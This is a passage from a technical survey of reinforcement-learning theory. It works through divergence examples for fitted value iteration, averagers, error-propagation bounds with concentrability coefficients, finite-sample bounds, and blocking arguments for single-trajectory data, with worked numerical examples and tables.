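Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, give an example with two states and no decisions in which fitted iteration can diverge. Both states always lead to the second, and every reward is zero, so V* is zero everywhere. The class F contains the functions that assign w to the first state and 2w to the second, for any number w, so it includes V* (at w = 0).

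If the current fit has weight w, the exact backup is 2γw in both states. Least squares then chooses the w′ that minimises

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, or w′ = (6γ/5)·w. For γ above 5/6 the weight grows in every round, from any starting point except zero. At γ = 0.9 it grows by 8% per round, which makes it about 2,200 times larger after 100 rounds. One round from w = 1 looks like this:

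| γ = 0.9 | First state | Second state | Largest value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current fit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Exact backup | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| New fit | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.71 |

The backup shrinks the largest value, because it is a γ-contraction, but the regression then increases it by more. Measured by root mean square, the regression shrinks the values and the backup increases them by more. Munos, in *Finite-Time Bounds for Sampling-Based Fitted Dynamic Programming*, states the general problem that dynamic programming contracts the largest gap and regression does not expand the average gap, but the two steps together may contract neither.

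Baird had published a counterexample in 1995. According to Munos and Szepesvári, both his example and the two-state one combine a finite MDP, exact backups and a linear class that contains V*, and both have infinite inherent Bellman error. In the two-state example, the distance from F to the backup grows in proportion to w. Capping w would stop this growth, but w would climb to the cap and stay there. Divergence can also occur when the agent has decisions to make. In *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, Fairbank and Alonso construct divergent examples in which the agent follows the greedy policy.

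Divergence also depends on where the data come from. If a share q of the regression weight falls on the first state, the same calculation gives w′ = 2γw·(2 − q)/(4 − 3q). Equal weights (q = ½) give the factor 1.2γ. A trajectory of 1,000 steps visits the first state at most once, so q is at most 0.001 and the factor is at most 1.00025γ, which exceeds 1 only for γ above about 0.99975. This fits a later result for two algorithms that learn from the states their own policy visits. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* shows that their weights may oscillate forever but cannot leave a bounded region.

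### Averagers

The regression step does damage by producing a fitted value of 2.16 when the largest target is only 1.8. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for averagers, a family of methods whose fitted values cannot exceed the largest target. An averager sets the fitted value at each state to a weighted average of the targets, with non-negative weights that sum to 1 and do not depend on the targets. Examples are k-nearest-neighbour regression with fixed centres, linear interpolation between fixed points, and state aggregation, which gives all the states in a group the same value.

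If two sets of targets differ by at most d everywhere, their weighted averages also differ by at most d. A backup followed by an averager is therefore a γ-contraction in the maximum norm, and repeating it converges to a unique limit. Aggregating the two states above gives w′ = γw, so w goes to zero. Gordon also observed that the approximate algorithm is an exact algorithm for a modified MDP, because the averaging weights are non-negative and sum to 1 and can therefore serve as transition probabilities.

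Convergence does not guarantee that the limit is close to V*. Let e be the largest difference in V* between two states in the same group. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that the limit is within e/(1−γ) of V* and that its greedy policy loses at most 2γe/(1−γ)², whatever distribution the algorithm uses to sample states within each group. They also show that both bounds are attained in some MDP.

For the machine with γ = 0.5, putting worn and broken in one group gives e = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With equal weights, the iteration converges to 1.5 for good and 0.5 for the other two states. The largest error is 0.3, for the worn machine, and the bound is 0.8. Here running and repairing tie in both the worn and the broken state. An owner who chooses to run the machine whenever the two tie never repairs it and loses 0.4 on a broken machine, while the bound on this loss is 1.6.

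Neither least squares on general linear features nor a neural network is an averager. Analysing these methods therefore requires allowing for some error in each round and tracking its effect on the final policy.

### The bound for the largest error

Let e_k = TV_k − V_{k+1} be the error in round k's approximation of the exact backup, and suppose |e_k| ≤ ε in every state and every round. The bound on the final loss takes two steps.

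1. The backup shrinks the gap to V* by a factor γ and the fit adds at most ε, so the largest gap d_k between V* and V_k satisfies d_{k+1} ≤ γd_k + ε. After many rounds it is at most ε/(1−γ).
2. Let π be the greedy policy for the last fit V_K, let d be the largest gap between V* and V_K, and let L be the policy's largest loss. Write T_π for the backup that always uses π's action. Since π is greedy, T_πV_K = TV_K, and so V* − V^π = (TV* − TV_K) + (T_πV_K − T_πV^π). The first bracket is at most γd. The second is at most γ(d + L), because V_K and V^π differ by at most d + L. Hence L ≤ 2γd + γL, or L ≤ 2γd/(1−γ).

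Together they give

loss ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)²

plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from errors accumulating over the rounds of fitting, the other from the policy repeating its mistakes over the steps of acting. Munos and Szepesvári describe the constant as unimprovable. It rises from 180 at γ = 0.9 to 19,800 at γ = 0.99.

Regression cannot readily supply such an ε because it controls only the average squared error under the data distribution μ. On the run-to-failure log, the root-mean-square error was 0.016, but the error for running a worn machine was 0.5.

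### Following the error through fixed policies

Munos's solution was to track where each error propagates. This is difficult because the maximum in T makes it nonlinear. He got around the difficulty by comparing T with the backups T_π of well-chosen fixed policies, using the fact that TV ≥ T_πV for every π, with equality when π is greedy for V.

Let P_π V be the expected value of V at the next state under π, so that T_πV = r_π + γP_πV, where r_π is the reward under π. Write P* for this operator under an optimal policy and P_k for it under the policy greedy for V_k. For the upper bound, replace TV_k by the smaller backup of V_k under the optimal policy. For the lower bound, replace V* = TV* by its smaller backup under the greedy policy of round k. This gives, in every state,

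γP_k(V* − V_k) + e_k ≤ V* − V_{k+1} ≤ γP*(V* − V_k) + e_k

Both sides are linear in V* − V_k, so the inequalities can be iterated from round 0 to round K. The loss of the final greedy policy obeys an inequality of the same kind, by the argument of step 2 above with operators instead of largest gaps:

V* − V^{π_K} ≤ γ(I − γP_K)⁻¹(P* − P_K)(V* − V_K)

The inverse is the sum I + γP_K + γ²P_K² + ..., which follows the policy over all future steps and has no negative entries, so it preserves inequalities. Inserting the upper bound on V* − V_K after P* and the lower bound after P_K, and taking absolute values, gives

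V* − V^{π_K} ≤ (I − γP_K)⁻¹ · Σ γ^{K−k} [ (P*)^{K−k} + P_K P_{K−1} ⋯ P_{k+1} ] |e_k| + (a term of order γ^{K+1})

with k running from 0 to K − 1. Each product of operators averages |e_k| over the states that some sequence of policies reaches. If |e_k| ≤ ε everywhere, every such average is at most ε and the sum is at most 2γε/(1−γ)², the previous bound. Nothing has been lost so far, and the averages can now be compared with the averages that regression controls.

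Suppose the starting state is drawn from ρ, and that after m steps the probability of each state is at most c times its probability under μ. Then the average of |e_k|^p over the states reached is at most c times its average under μ. This change of measure can be applied inside the sum because, by Jensen's inequality, the p-th power of an average is at most the average of the p-th powers. Taking the p-th root leaves a factor of c^{1/p}.

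Munos and Szepesvári define three coefficients for this purpose.

- Cμ is the largest ratio P(y|x, a)/μ(y) over all states x and y and actions a. For continuous states, probability densities take the place of the probabilities.
- c(m) is the largest ratio, over all states y and all sequences of m policies, between the probability of being in y after m steps from ρ and μ(y).
- Cρ,μ = (1−γ)² Σ m·γ^{m−1}·c(m), summed over m ≥ 1, is a weighted average of the c(m), since the weights sum to 1.

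The factor m counts the ways in which m steps can divide between the acting of the final policy and the rounds of fitting. Since the last of the m steps spreads probability by at most Cμ·μ, whatever came before it, c(m) never exceeds Cμ. If ‖e_k‖, the p-th root of the average of |e_k|^p under μ, is at most ε in every round, then the loss, averaged over ρ in the same way, is at most

2γ/(1−γ)² · (Cρ,μ)^{1/p} · ε + η

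where η shrinks with the number of rounds. For squared-error regression p is 2 and the coefficient enters through its square root. As p grows the root tends to 1 and the bound for the largest error returns. The price of an average norm shows in η: the number of rounds that the proof requires is proportional to p. With γ = 0.99, Vmax = 100 and p = 2, making η equal to 1 takes about 3,000 rounds.

When Cμ is finite, the same bound holds in every state with Cμ in place of Cρ,μ, even though the regression controls only the average error. This is because every term in the bound includes at least one transition, which spreads the next state widely enough that no policy can put much probability on the few states where the fit is bad.

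### The coefficients in noisy and deterministic systems

The test problem of Munos and Szepesvári has one state variable, a product's accumulated use x, which ranges from 0 to 10. Keeping the product adds a random amount of use with density 0.5·e^(−0.5t), and replacing it resets x to zero before the same random addition. If the data are uniform, μ has density 0.1, so Cμ is 0.5/0.1 = 5. From any start, replacing at step m gives density 0.5 near zero, so c(m) is 5 for every m and Cρ,μ is also 5. With their γ = 0.6 and p = 2, the multiplier on the per-round error is 7.5 × √5, about 17. A per-round error of 0.1 therefore adds at most 1.7 to the final loss, while V* ranges from −19 for a new product to −49 for a worn one.

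In an example without noise, a point moves around a circle of circumference 1 by a fixed irrational distance at each step, and the agent chooses clockwise or counterclockwise. Both μ and ρ are uniform. The next state is certain, so it has no density and Cμ is infinite. But a point's position after m steps depends only on where it started and how many steps were clockwise, so a point at y must have started at one of m + 1 places. Some sequence of policies brings all of them to y, which gives c(m) = m + 1 and Cρ,μ = 2/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 20, and its square root, about 4.5, is a tolerable factor. The difficulty with continuous actions is that if the agent could choose any distance, one policy would send the whole circle to a single point and c(1) would be infinite.

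| System, uniform data | Cμ | c(m) | Cρ,μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with random use | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two shifts on a circle, uniform start | ∞ | m + 1 | 2/(1−γ) |
| x → x/2 on [0, 1], uniform start | ∞ | 2^m | 2(1−γ)²/(1−2γ)² if γ < ½, otherwise ∞ |
| Any deterministic system with continuous states, one fixed start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

Cρ,μ is finite when c(m) grows more slowly than (1/γ)^m. Munos and Szepesvári interpret this as a weak stability condition, by analogy with Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast a system amplifies small differences. The halving map is stable in the ordinary sense, since all its trajectories approach zero, but its coefficient is infinite for γ ≥ ½ because probability concentrates near zero, where uniform data are sparse. Drawing more data near zero, with density 1/(2√x), lowers c(m) to 2·2^(m/2) and makes the coefficient finite for γ below about 0.707.

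Finite MDPs have finite coefficients if μ gives every state some weight, though they may be large. For the three-state machine, Cμ is 3 under uniform data and 1,000 under the run-to-failure log, because only one row in a thousand of the log concerns the worn state and repairing a broken machine always leads to that state. Fitted Q-iteration needs the ratio for state-action pairs, which is infinite here because the log contains no repairs.

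Munos and Szepesvári left open whether such conditions are necessary. They also repeated a suggestion that μ should resemble the distribution of states a near-optimal policy visits, but nobody knows that distribution before solving the problem.

### Later rounds and averaged ratios

The bound above uses the largest error of any round, although the factor γ^{K−k} in its derivation discounts early errors. In 2010 Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári kept this factor in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, weighting round k in proportion to γ^{K−k−1}. At γ = 0.9, an error made 50 rounds before the end has about 0.5% of the weight of one in the last round. They therefore advise using more samples, or a richer function class, in later rounds. They tested this on a 100-state chain with two actions, drawing fresh data every 20 rounds. Batches that grew over time gave a clearly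 smaller final error than equal batches with the same total number of samples. Fitted Q-iteration on a fixed log cannot move samples to later rounds, but it can still use a richer function class there.

"Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration" (2010) also replaces the largest ratio between the policy's state distribution and the data distribution μ with the root mean square of that ratio under μ. Suppose the data are uniform over 10,000 states, and a policy visits the states uniformly except for an extra probability of 0.01 on one of them. The largest ratio is about 101, which enters the older bound as √101 ≈ 10. The root-mean-square ratio is 1.4, so a large ratio at a state that is rare under μ now adds little to the bound.

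The gain is smaller than Farahmand and colleagues suggest for their own example, a chain of N states on which the policy drifts to one end. There the largest ratio tends to N and the root-mean-square ratio to √N, and they conclude that the multiplier on the regression error falls from order √N to order N^(1/4). But for the expected loss their theorem uses the root-mean-square ratio itself, without a further root, so the multiplier stays at order √N. No change of measure could do better on this chain, because an error confined to the end state is √N times as large there as its root mean square under uniform data.

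Another claimed gain is that their coefficient for value iteration contains one free policy, followed by the optimal one, whereas c(m) allows a different policy at every step. This is hard to reconcile with the products P_K P_{K−1} ⋯ P_{k+1} above, in which the greedy policies of different rounds all appear.

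## Finite-sample bounds for fitted value iteration, 2005–2008

The error-propagation bounds take the regression error of each round as given. To derive sample sizes from them, one must bound that error when the regression targets come from an earlier fit. Murphy's *A Generalization Error for Q-Learning* (2005) did this for problems with a few decisions, and Munos and Szepesvári independently did it for discounted problems.

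### A few decisions without the Markov assumption

Murphy's main example is a clinical trial for a chronic disorder, in which doctors give a patient another randomly chosen treatment after every relapse. The data are n independent trajectories with T + 1 decisions each, where T is typically between 2 and 4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and doctors choose each treatment with probability at least 1/L at every decision. The analysis does not need the Markov property, so what happens next may depend on the patient's whole history.

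The algorithm, batch Q-learning, works backwards from the last decision. It estimates Q_T by regressing the last reward on the history and the last treatment. For the decision before, the regression target is the reward plus the maximum of Q_T over treatments at the next history, and so on back to the first decision. This is fitted Q-iteration with one round per decision and a separate function class for each. Every regression uses the same n trajectories.

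Errors at late decisions reach the early ones with large multipliers. If the classes contain the optimal functions Q*_t, then

mean of (Q_t − Q*_t)² ≤ 2 · Σ (16L)^{i−t} · (excess squared loss of Q_i over Q*_i), with i running from t to T

The factor L appears because the target uses the value of the treatment that looks best, which perhaps only one patient in L received. The 16 comes from completing a square in the proof. Converting these errors into the loss of the final policy introduces another factor of up to L^{(t+1)/2}, because a patient in the trial may follow the policy's first t + 1 choices with probability as low as L^{−(t+1)}.

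For a finite class, Murphy concludes that the average loss is at most 12√L·ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

n = (3M′)² · (16L)^{2(T+2)} / (2ε⁴) · log(2(T+1)|F|/δ)

F contains the differences between the maximum of Q_{t+1} over actions and Q_t, and M′ bounds their size. For infinite classes, a covering number replaces |F|. In a trial with three decisions, two treatments chosen by coin flip, and a thousand functions in F, the bound requires about 4 × 10¹⁹ patients to keep the loss below 1, out of a possible 3, with probability 0.95. Each further decision multiplies this number by at least 1,024.

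Some exponential growth is unavoidable without the Markov property. Suppose patients benefit only from one sequence of treatments. In a trial with three decisions, one patient in eight receives that sequence, and each further decision halves the share. The number of patients must therefore grow by a factor of at least two with each decision, though two is still far less than 1,024.

The fourth power of ε comes from the proof method, which bounds the gap between the average and the expected squared loss over the whole class. That gap falls as n^(−1/2), so the error, which is its square root, falls only as n^(−1/4). Murphy attributes the fourth power to each loss depending on two functions, Q_t and Q_{t+1}. For linear features, a second theorem uses the equations that define the least-squares solution directly, and the number of trajectories it requires grows only as ε^(−2), though still exponentially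 with T.

The bound also covers classes that do not contain Q*_t, because the proof can add Q*_t to the class as one extra function. But the bound then includes the training error of the fit, which contains the noise in the patients' outcomes and so does not vanish as the number of patients grows.

### One round of fitted value iteration

In a discounted MDP, the concentrability coefficient replaces these powers of L. The remaining step is to bound the error of a single round. In the algorithm of Munos and Szepesvári, let V̂ be the targets at the N base states, each computed from M next states per action, and let V′ be the member of F that fits them best in the p-norm, where p = 2 gives least squares.

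Write ‖·‖ for the p-norm under the distribution μ of the base states, and ‖·‖_N for the same norm computed on the N base states actually drawn. Let f* be the member of F closest to TV, and d(TV, F) its distance from TV. Their Lemma 1 concerns a function V fixed in advance, with V and all of F bounded by Vmax. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖V′ − TV‖ ≤ d(TV, F) + ε

provided that

N > 128 · (8Vmax/ε)^{2p} · [log(1/δ) + log(32 · N(s, F))], with s = (ε/4)^p / 8

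M > 8 · (Rmax + γVmax)² / ε² · [log(1/δ) + log(8N|A|)]

where N(s, F) is the expected covering number on the sample, N alone is the number of base states and |A| is the number of actions. The proof is a chain of five inequalities:

1. ‖V′ − TV‖ ≤ ‖V′ − TV‖_N + ε/4
2. ‖V′ − TV‖_N ≤ ‖V′ − V̂‖_N + ε/4
3. ‖V′ − V̂‖_N ≤ ‖f* − V̂‖_N
4. ‖f* − V̂‖_N ≤ ‖f* − TV‖_N + ε/4
5. ‖f* − TV‖_N ≤ ‖f* − TV‖ + ε/4

Inequality 3 holds because V′ fits the targets at least as well as f* does. Inequalities 1 and 5 compare a sample average with its mean. V′ depends on the sample, so the proof uses Pollard's inequality to bound the largest gap between the two over all of F. The functions being averaged are |f − TV|^p, which can be as large as (2Vmax)^p, and a gap of ε/4 between the norms implies a gap of at least (ε/4)^p between their p-th powers. Substituting these two values into the exponent in Pollard's inequality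 gives the condition on N, including its power of 2p.

Inequalities 2 and 4 require accurate targets. Hoeffding's inequality, with the failure probability split over all N|A| pairs of base state and action, keeps every average within ε/4 of its mean. At each base state, the largest average over actions is then within ε/4 of the largest mean, which is TV at that state.

Two constants need correcting. Hoeffding's inequality uses the full width of the interval containing each draw, 2(Rmax + γVmax), but Munos and Szepesvári use half of it, so the 8 in the condition on M should be 32. The condition on N needs a finer cover than s, because the proof applies Pollard's inequality to p-th powers but covers F itself. For p = 2, two such squares can differ by 4Vmax times as much as the functions do. The finer cover affects the condition on N only through the logarithm.

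### Why the number of next states must grow

The maximum of averages is biased upwards, and only a larger M reduces this bias. If the targets were only noisy, M = 1 would be best, because a new base state helps more than another draw at an old one. Suppose two actions have the same true value and each draw has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The average of M draws then has standard deviation σ/√M, and the larger of the two averages is too high by 0.56σ/√M in expectation, so halving the bias takes four times as many draws.

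Ignoring logarithms, N × M per round grows as ε^(−(2p+2)), while the same proof technique gives ε^(−2p) for plain regression. For least squares (p = 2), these are ε^(−6) and ε^(−4). Munos and Szepesvári expected that fitting action-value functions would remove the extra factor of ε^(−2), but the function class would then have about |A| times the pseudo-dimension.

### Fresh samples and reused samples

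If every round draws fresh samples, they are independent of the previous fit V_k. Lemma 1 then holds whatever V_k is, and a failure probability of δ/K per round keeps the total failure probability over K rounds to at most δ.

When every round uses the same sample, Lemma 2 of Munos and Szepesvári makes both halves of the proof hold for every possible V_k in F at once. The condition on N then involves a cover of the differences f − Tg, with f and g in F. The condition on M gains the entropy of F, because the average of r + γg(next state) must now be close to its mean for all g in F together.

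Only the size of the cover of the differences matters, and it can be bounded without knowing T because T is a γ-contraction. Suppose a parameter vector θ indexes the functions in F, and changing θ by a distance t changes f_θ by at most Lt at any state, where L is now a Lipschitz constant. Then Tf_θ changes by at most γLt. A cover of the parameter set at scale ε/(γL) therefore gives a cover of all the backups at scale ε, and an ε/2-cover of F combined with an ε/2-cover of the backups gives an ε-cover of the differences. For linear functions θ·φ(x), L is the largest length of the feature vector φ(x).

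For example, with five features, γ = 0.9, and a parameter ball of radius R with RL = 10ε, the volume bound gives an entropy of at most 15.2 for F at scale ε and 36.6 for the differences. Reusing the sample therefore increases the entropy bound by a factor of about 2.4, whereas drawing fresh samples multiplies the amount of data by K.

Current work still treats fresh and reused data separately. In *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026) analyse fitted Q-iteration with a fresh batch in each round, where conditioning on the past fixes the targets. When a single independent data set is reused in all rounds, they use the older argument, which is uniform over pairs of fit and target. Neither argument covers replay, in which an agent repeatedly refits to transitions that its own earlier versions collected.

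### The bound for the final policy

Combining the one-round lemma with error propagation gives the main theorem. For any ε and δ, there are finite K, N and M such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖V* − V^{π_K}‖ ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · C^{1/p} · d(TF, F) + ε

where the norm weights states by ρ, C is the concentrability coefficient Cρ,μ, and d(TF, F) is the inherent Bellman error. It holds for fresh and for reused samples. Everything except the inherent Bellman error vanishes with enough data.

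The proof splits ε in half between the stopping term and the estimation error, so each round must be accurate to ε(1−γ)²/(4γC^{1/p}). Substituting this into Lemma 1, with p = 2 and fixed Rmax, makes N × M grow as C³/((1−γ)¹⁸ε⁶), apart from logarithms. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 therefore multiplies N × M by about 10¹⁸ for the same absolute loss. The theorem as stated lists only the logarithm of 1/(1−γ) next to Vmax, but the substitution produces a power of 1/(1−γ).

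If F has pseudo-dimension D, Haussler's bound removes the covering numbers, and for fresh samples the estimation error is of order

(D/N)^{1/(2p)} + (1/M)^{1/2}

with logarithms and the factors of the MDP left out. Given n̂ = N × M draws per round, the two terms balance at N = D^{1/(p+1)} · n̂^{p/(p+1)} and M = (n̂/D)^{1/(p+1)}. With n draws in total, the error is then (n/(KD))^(−1/(2p+2)), which for least squares is a rate of n^(−1/6).

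| Method and proof, squared loss | Error after n samples | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| FVI, Munos and Szepesvári | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| Plain regression, same proof technique | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| FVI with a sharper regression bound | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Plain regression with the sharper bound | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

Munos and Szepesvári thought the bound in the third row was achievable with a constant larger than 1 in front of the approximation error, but they did not prove it. Haußmann and colleagues have since proved a rate of n^(−1/2) for fitted Q-iteration with finitely many actions, assuming Bellman completeness and a function class whose entropy grows only polylogarithmically.

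With reused samples, the optimised error is (n/(D′D))^(−1/(2p+2)), where D′ is the pseudo-dimension of the differences f − Tg. This is smaller than the error with fresh samples when K exceeds D′. The best K is of order 1/(1−γ), about 100 at γ = 0.99. Reuse therefore helps in problems with long horizons, where fresh sampling has to divide the samples among many rounds.

Acting on V_K also requires the expected next value of each action, which Munos and Szepesvári estimate by drawing more samples from the simulator at each state the agent visits. Their guarantee for the resulting policy has 4γ instead of 2γ in front of the approximation term.

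### Inherent Bellman error in smooth problems

A larger class F need not have a smaller inherent Bellman error, but Munos and Szepesvári found a condition under which enlarging F does help. Suppose that moving the starting state by a distance t changes the expected reward by at most L_r·t and the next-state distribution by at most L_P·t in total variation. Then for every V bounded by Vmax, however jagged, the backup TV has Lipschitz constant at most

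L_r + γ · Vmax · L_P

All backups therefore lie in one fixed class of Lipschitz functions, which stays the same as F is enlarged. If F approximates that class well, its inherent Bellman error is small. For polynomials or wavelets, the approximation error falls at known rates. If F grows with the sample size but its pseudo-dimension grows more slowly than the sample size, the loss of the final policy goes to zero. The user does not need to know the Lipschitz constants.

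The range bound Vmax also raises this constant. In the replacement problem introduced earlier, L_r = 4, L_P = 1 and Vmax = 100. The formula gives 64, but the slope of V* is never steeper than 7.7.

Smoothness does not remove the dependence on dimension. Munos and Szepesvári cite a 1989 result of Chow and Tsitsiklis for smooth MDPs on the d-dimensional unit cube with bounded transition densities. It shows that any algorithm that guarantees an ε-accurate value function must query some of these MDPs at least order (1/ε)^d times. Regression already has this difficulty, since a one-step problem is a regression problem.

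### The replacement experiment

Munos and Szepesvári tested the algorithm on the replacement problem with γ = 0.6. Keeping a product with accumulated use x costs 4x per step and replacing it costs 30, so the best policy replaces it once x exceeds 4.87. V* falls until that point, where it has a kink, and is flat beyond it. They fitted polynomials to N = 100 or 1,000 base states with M = 10 or 100 next states, ran K = 20 rounds and averaged the results over 100 runs.

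As the degree of the polynomials rose, the largest gap between V_K and V* first fell, because richer polynomials approximate the backups better, and then rose again through overfitting. Larger samples weakened the rise. An earlier version, Szepesvári and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, gives the numbers for some combinations:

| Base states N | Next states M | Degree | Largest error |
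|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.21 |

At degree 4, a thousand times as much data reduces the error only from 1.23 to 0.78, so most of the remaining error is approximation error. The errors are largest near the kink, which polynomials fit poorly, and at the ends of the interval. Munos and Szepesvári suggest sampling more base states near the ends or using splines. The greedy policy's loss vanished so quickly that they plotted the error of V_K instead.

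Ten next states suffice here because the two actions tie at only one point, x = 4.87. Calculated from the exact V*, the upward bias of the targets at that point is about 0.7 for M = 10 and 0.2 for M = 100. One unit of use away, one action is better by at least 4 and the bias is negligible. Lemma 1 must also cover problems in which actions tie everywhere.

A second experiment compared fresh and reused samples with the same total number of samples, using polynomials of degree 5, N = 100 and K = 10. The fresh version drew M = 10 next states in every round, and the reusing version drew M = 100 once. Over 50 runs, reuse left the bias almost unchanged and clearly reduced the variance. The theory did not predict which version would do better, since D′ is at least 7 for these polynomials and K was 10. The experiment covered only a single one-dimensional problem, and the reusing version had far more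 accurate targets, so the result is weak evidence about reuse in general.

### What the range bound costs

Lemma 1 requires far more data than the experiment used. The largest cost in one step is 40, at x = 10, so Rmax = 40 and Vmax = 40/0.4 = 100. For p = 2, δ = 0.05, a per-round error of ε = 10, and polynomials of degree 4, whose pseudo-dimension is 6 in Munos and Szepesvári's count, the leading factor is 128 × 80⁴, or 5.2 billion. The logarithms, with Haussler's bound for the covering number, multiply it by 53. Lemma 1 therefore requires about 2.8 × 10¹¹ base states, each with about 100,000 next states per action once the constant is corrected to 32. The experiment used 100 base states and 10 next states.

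The range accounts for part of the difference. N depends on the width of the interval in which the values lie, to the fourth power:

| Assumed range of the values | Base states required |
|---|---|
| −100 to 100, from Rmax/(1−γ) | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| −48.7 to 48.7, from the true V* | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| −75 to 0, from the option to replace | 4.9 × 10⁹ |

The second row assumes knowledge of V*, which the algorithm is supposed to find. The last row uses only simple facts about the problem. All rewards are negative, so no value exceeds 0. The owner can always replace the product for 30, so if a function never falls below −75, its backup never falls below −30 − 0.6 × 75 = −75. Truncating the fits to [−75, 0] saves a factor of 57 over the generic Vmax.

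The remaining factor of almost 50 million comes from the proof, which uses Pollard's loose constants and does not localise, so the range enters to the fourth power instead of the second. For comparison, linear regression usually has an error of about σ√(d/N). Averaging ten draws leaves noise of at most about σ = 1.8 in each target, so d = 5 coefficients and N = 100 base states give an error of about 0.4.

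An error of ε = 10 is also too large to be useful, because the propagation bound multiplies it by about 17. This gives a loss bound of 168, but no policy in this problem can lose more than 82. Ignoring the stopping term, reducing the loss bound to 10 would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ base states per round.

### Average rewards

Without a discount factor, Rmax/(1−γ) is infinite, so there is no fixed bound on the range of the value functions. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) analyses this case, where the agent maximises its average reward per step. Earlier results with function approximation required, for example, that every policy forgets its starting state at a common rate, or that the MDP is linear. Lee and Ryu assume only that the best average reward is the same from every state and satisfies a Bellman equation.

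Undiscounted backups are not contractions, and plain value iteration can fail to find a good policy. To address this, the algorithm uses an anchor, multiplying the fit by k/(k+2) after the regression in round k to pull it back towards the starting function, zero. The values still grow. With one state and a reward of 1 per step, plain iteration gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the anchored version gives 1/3, 2/3, 1 and so on. Lee and Ryu therefore let the range of the function class grow to kR in round k, where R bounds the reward.

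For least squares, the loss in average reward after K rounds is at most

√C · [ 8‖Q*‖/(K+2) + (2K/3) · (largest regression error of any round) ]

where Q* solves the Bellman equation and C is the concentrability coefficient. To bring this down to ε, K must be of order 1/ε and each regression error of order ε². The regression error in round k is of order kR/√n, so in the last rounds it is R/(ε√n). Setting this equal to ε² gives n of order ε^(−6), apart from logarithms and the entropy of the class, when the classes are Bellman complete.

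A second version of the algorithm also subtracts the midpoint between the largest and smallest fitted values each round. Subtracting a constant does not change the greedy policy, and it keeps the values within a fixed range of 2·max|Q*|. Because the range no longer grows, the factor k disappears from the regression error, and n falls by a factor of ε^(−2), to order ε^(−4).

When the data come from one long trajectory, Lee and Ryu obtain ε^(−12) without the subtraction and ε^(−8) with it. These exponents are twice those for independent samples because their bound on the squared regression error shrinks only as n^(−1/2) for dependent data, compared with 1/n for independent samples.

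## Samples from a single trajectory, 1994–2026

The proofs so far need independent samples. On a single path symmetrisation fails at its second step, because swapping a sample point with an independent copy now changes probabilities. Here are two independent runs of the three-state machine without repairs:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | good | good | worn | broken |
| Copy | good | worn | broken | broken |

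Swapping the entries at step 3 turns the path into good, good, broken, broken. That path is impossible, because a good machine always becomes worn before it breaks.

Dependence can also reduce the information in the data. Suppose a process on the interval from 0 to 1 stays put with probability 0.98 at each step and otherwise jumps to a uniformly random point. A function's values at states t steps apart then have correlation 0.98^t, which multiplies the variance of a long average by 1.98/0.02 = 99. An average over a million steps is therefore about as precise as one over 10,100 independent samples.

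### Blocking

Yu's 1994 blocking method treats distant stretches of the path as independent and adds the resulting error to the failure probability. That error depends on the β-mixing coefficient β_m, which is the average, over pasts, of the largest change that knowing the past makes to the probability of any event at least m steps ahead. For the jump process, β_m = 0.98^m, the probability of no jump in m steps.

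In *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (2008), Antos, Szepesvári and Munos used blocking to extend Pollard's inequality to a stationary path of N = 2mk steps, in which the state distribution does not change over time.

1. Cut the path into 2m blocks of k steps and label them alternately heads and tails.
2. If the average over the whole path misses the mean by more than ε, so does the average over the heads or the average over the tails. The two are equally likely to do so, which costs a factor of 2.
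3. Replace the heads by independent blocks with the same distribution. A tail of k steps separates any two heads, so this changes the probability of any event by at most mβ_{k+1}.
4. Treat the sum over each head as one observation and apply Pollard's inequality to the m independent sums.

For functions with values between −K and K the result is

P(largest gap over F > ε) ≤ 16 · E[N(ε/8, F on the heads)] · exp(−mε²/(128K²)) + 2mβ_{k+1}

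The exponent contains the number of blocks m in place of the number of samples in Pollard's inequality, so the effective sample size is N/(2k). Longer blocks shrink the mixing term but leave fewer blocks. The table gives the best block length for a million steps if the mixing term may account for at most 0.025 of the failure probability.

| Mixing coefficient | Block length k | Effective samples m |
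|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 500,000 |
| 0.98^m (jump process) | 553 | 904 |
| 1/m | 6,325 | 79 |

The jump process thus yields 904 effective samples, although its variance justifies about 10,100. For the step functions with ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, blocking requires about 560 million steps of this process, while Pollard's inequality requires 223,000 independent samples.

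If β_m = m^(−r) and the failure probability is fixed, the inequality of Antos and colleagues gives an error that shrinks faster than the logarithmic rate in N they expected, because the number of blocks grows as N^(r/(1+r)).

### Policy iteration on one path

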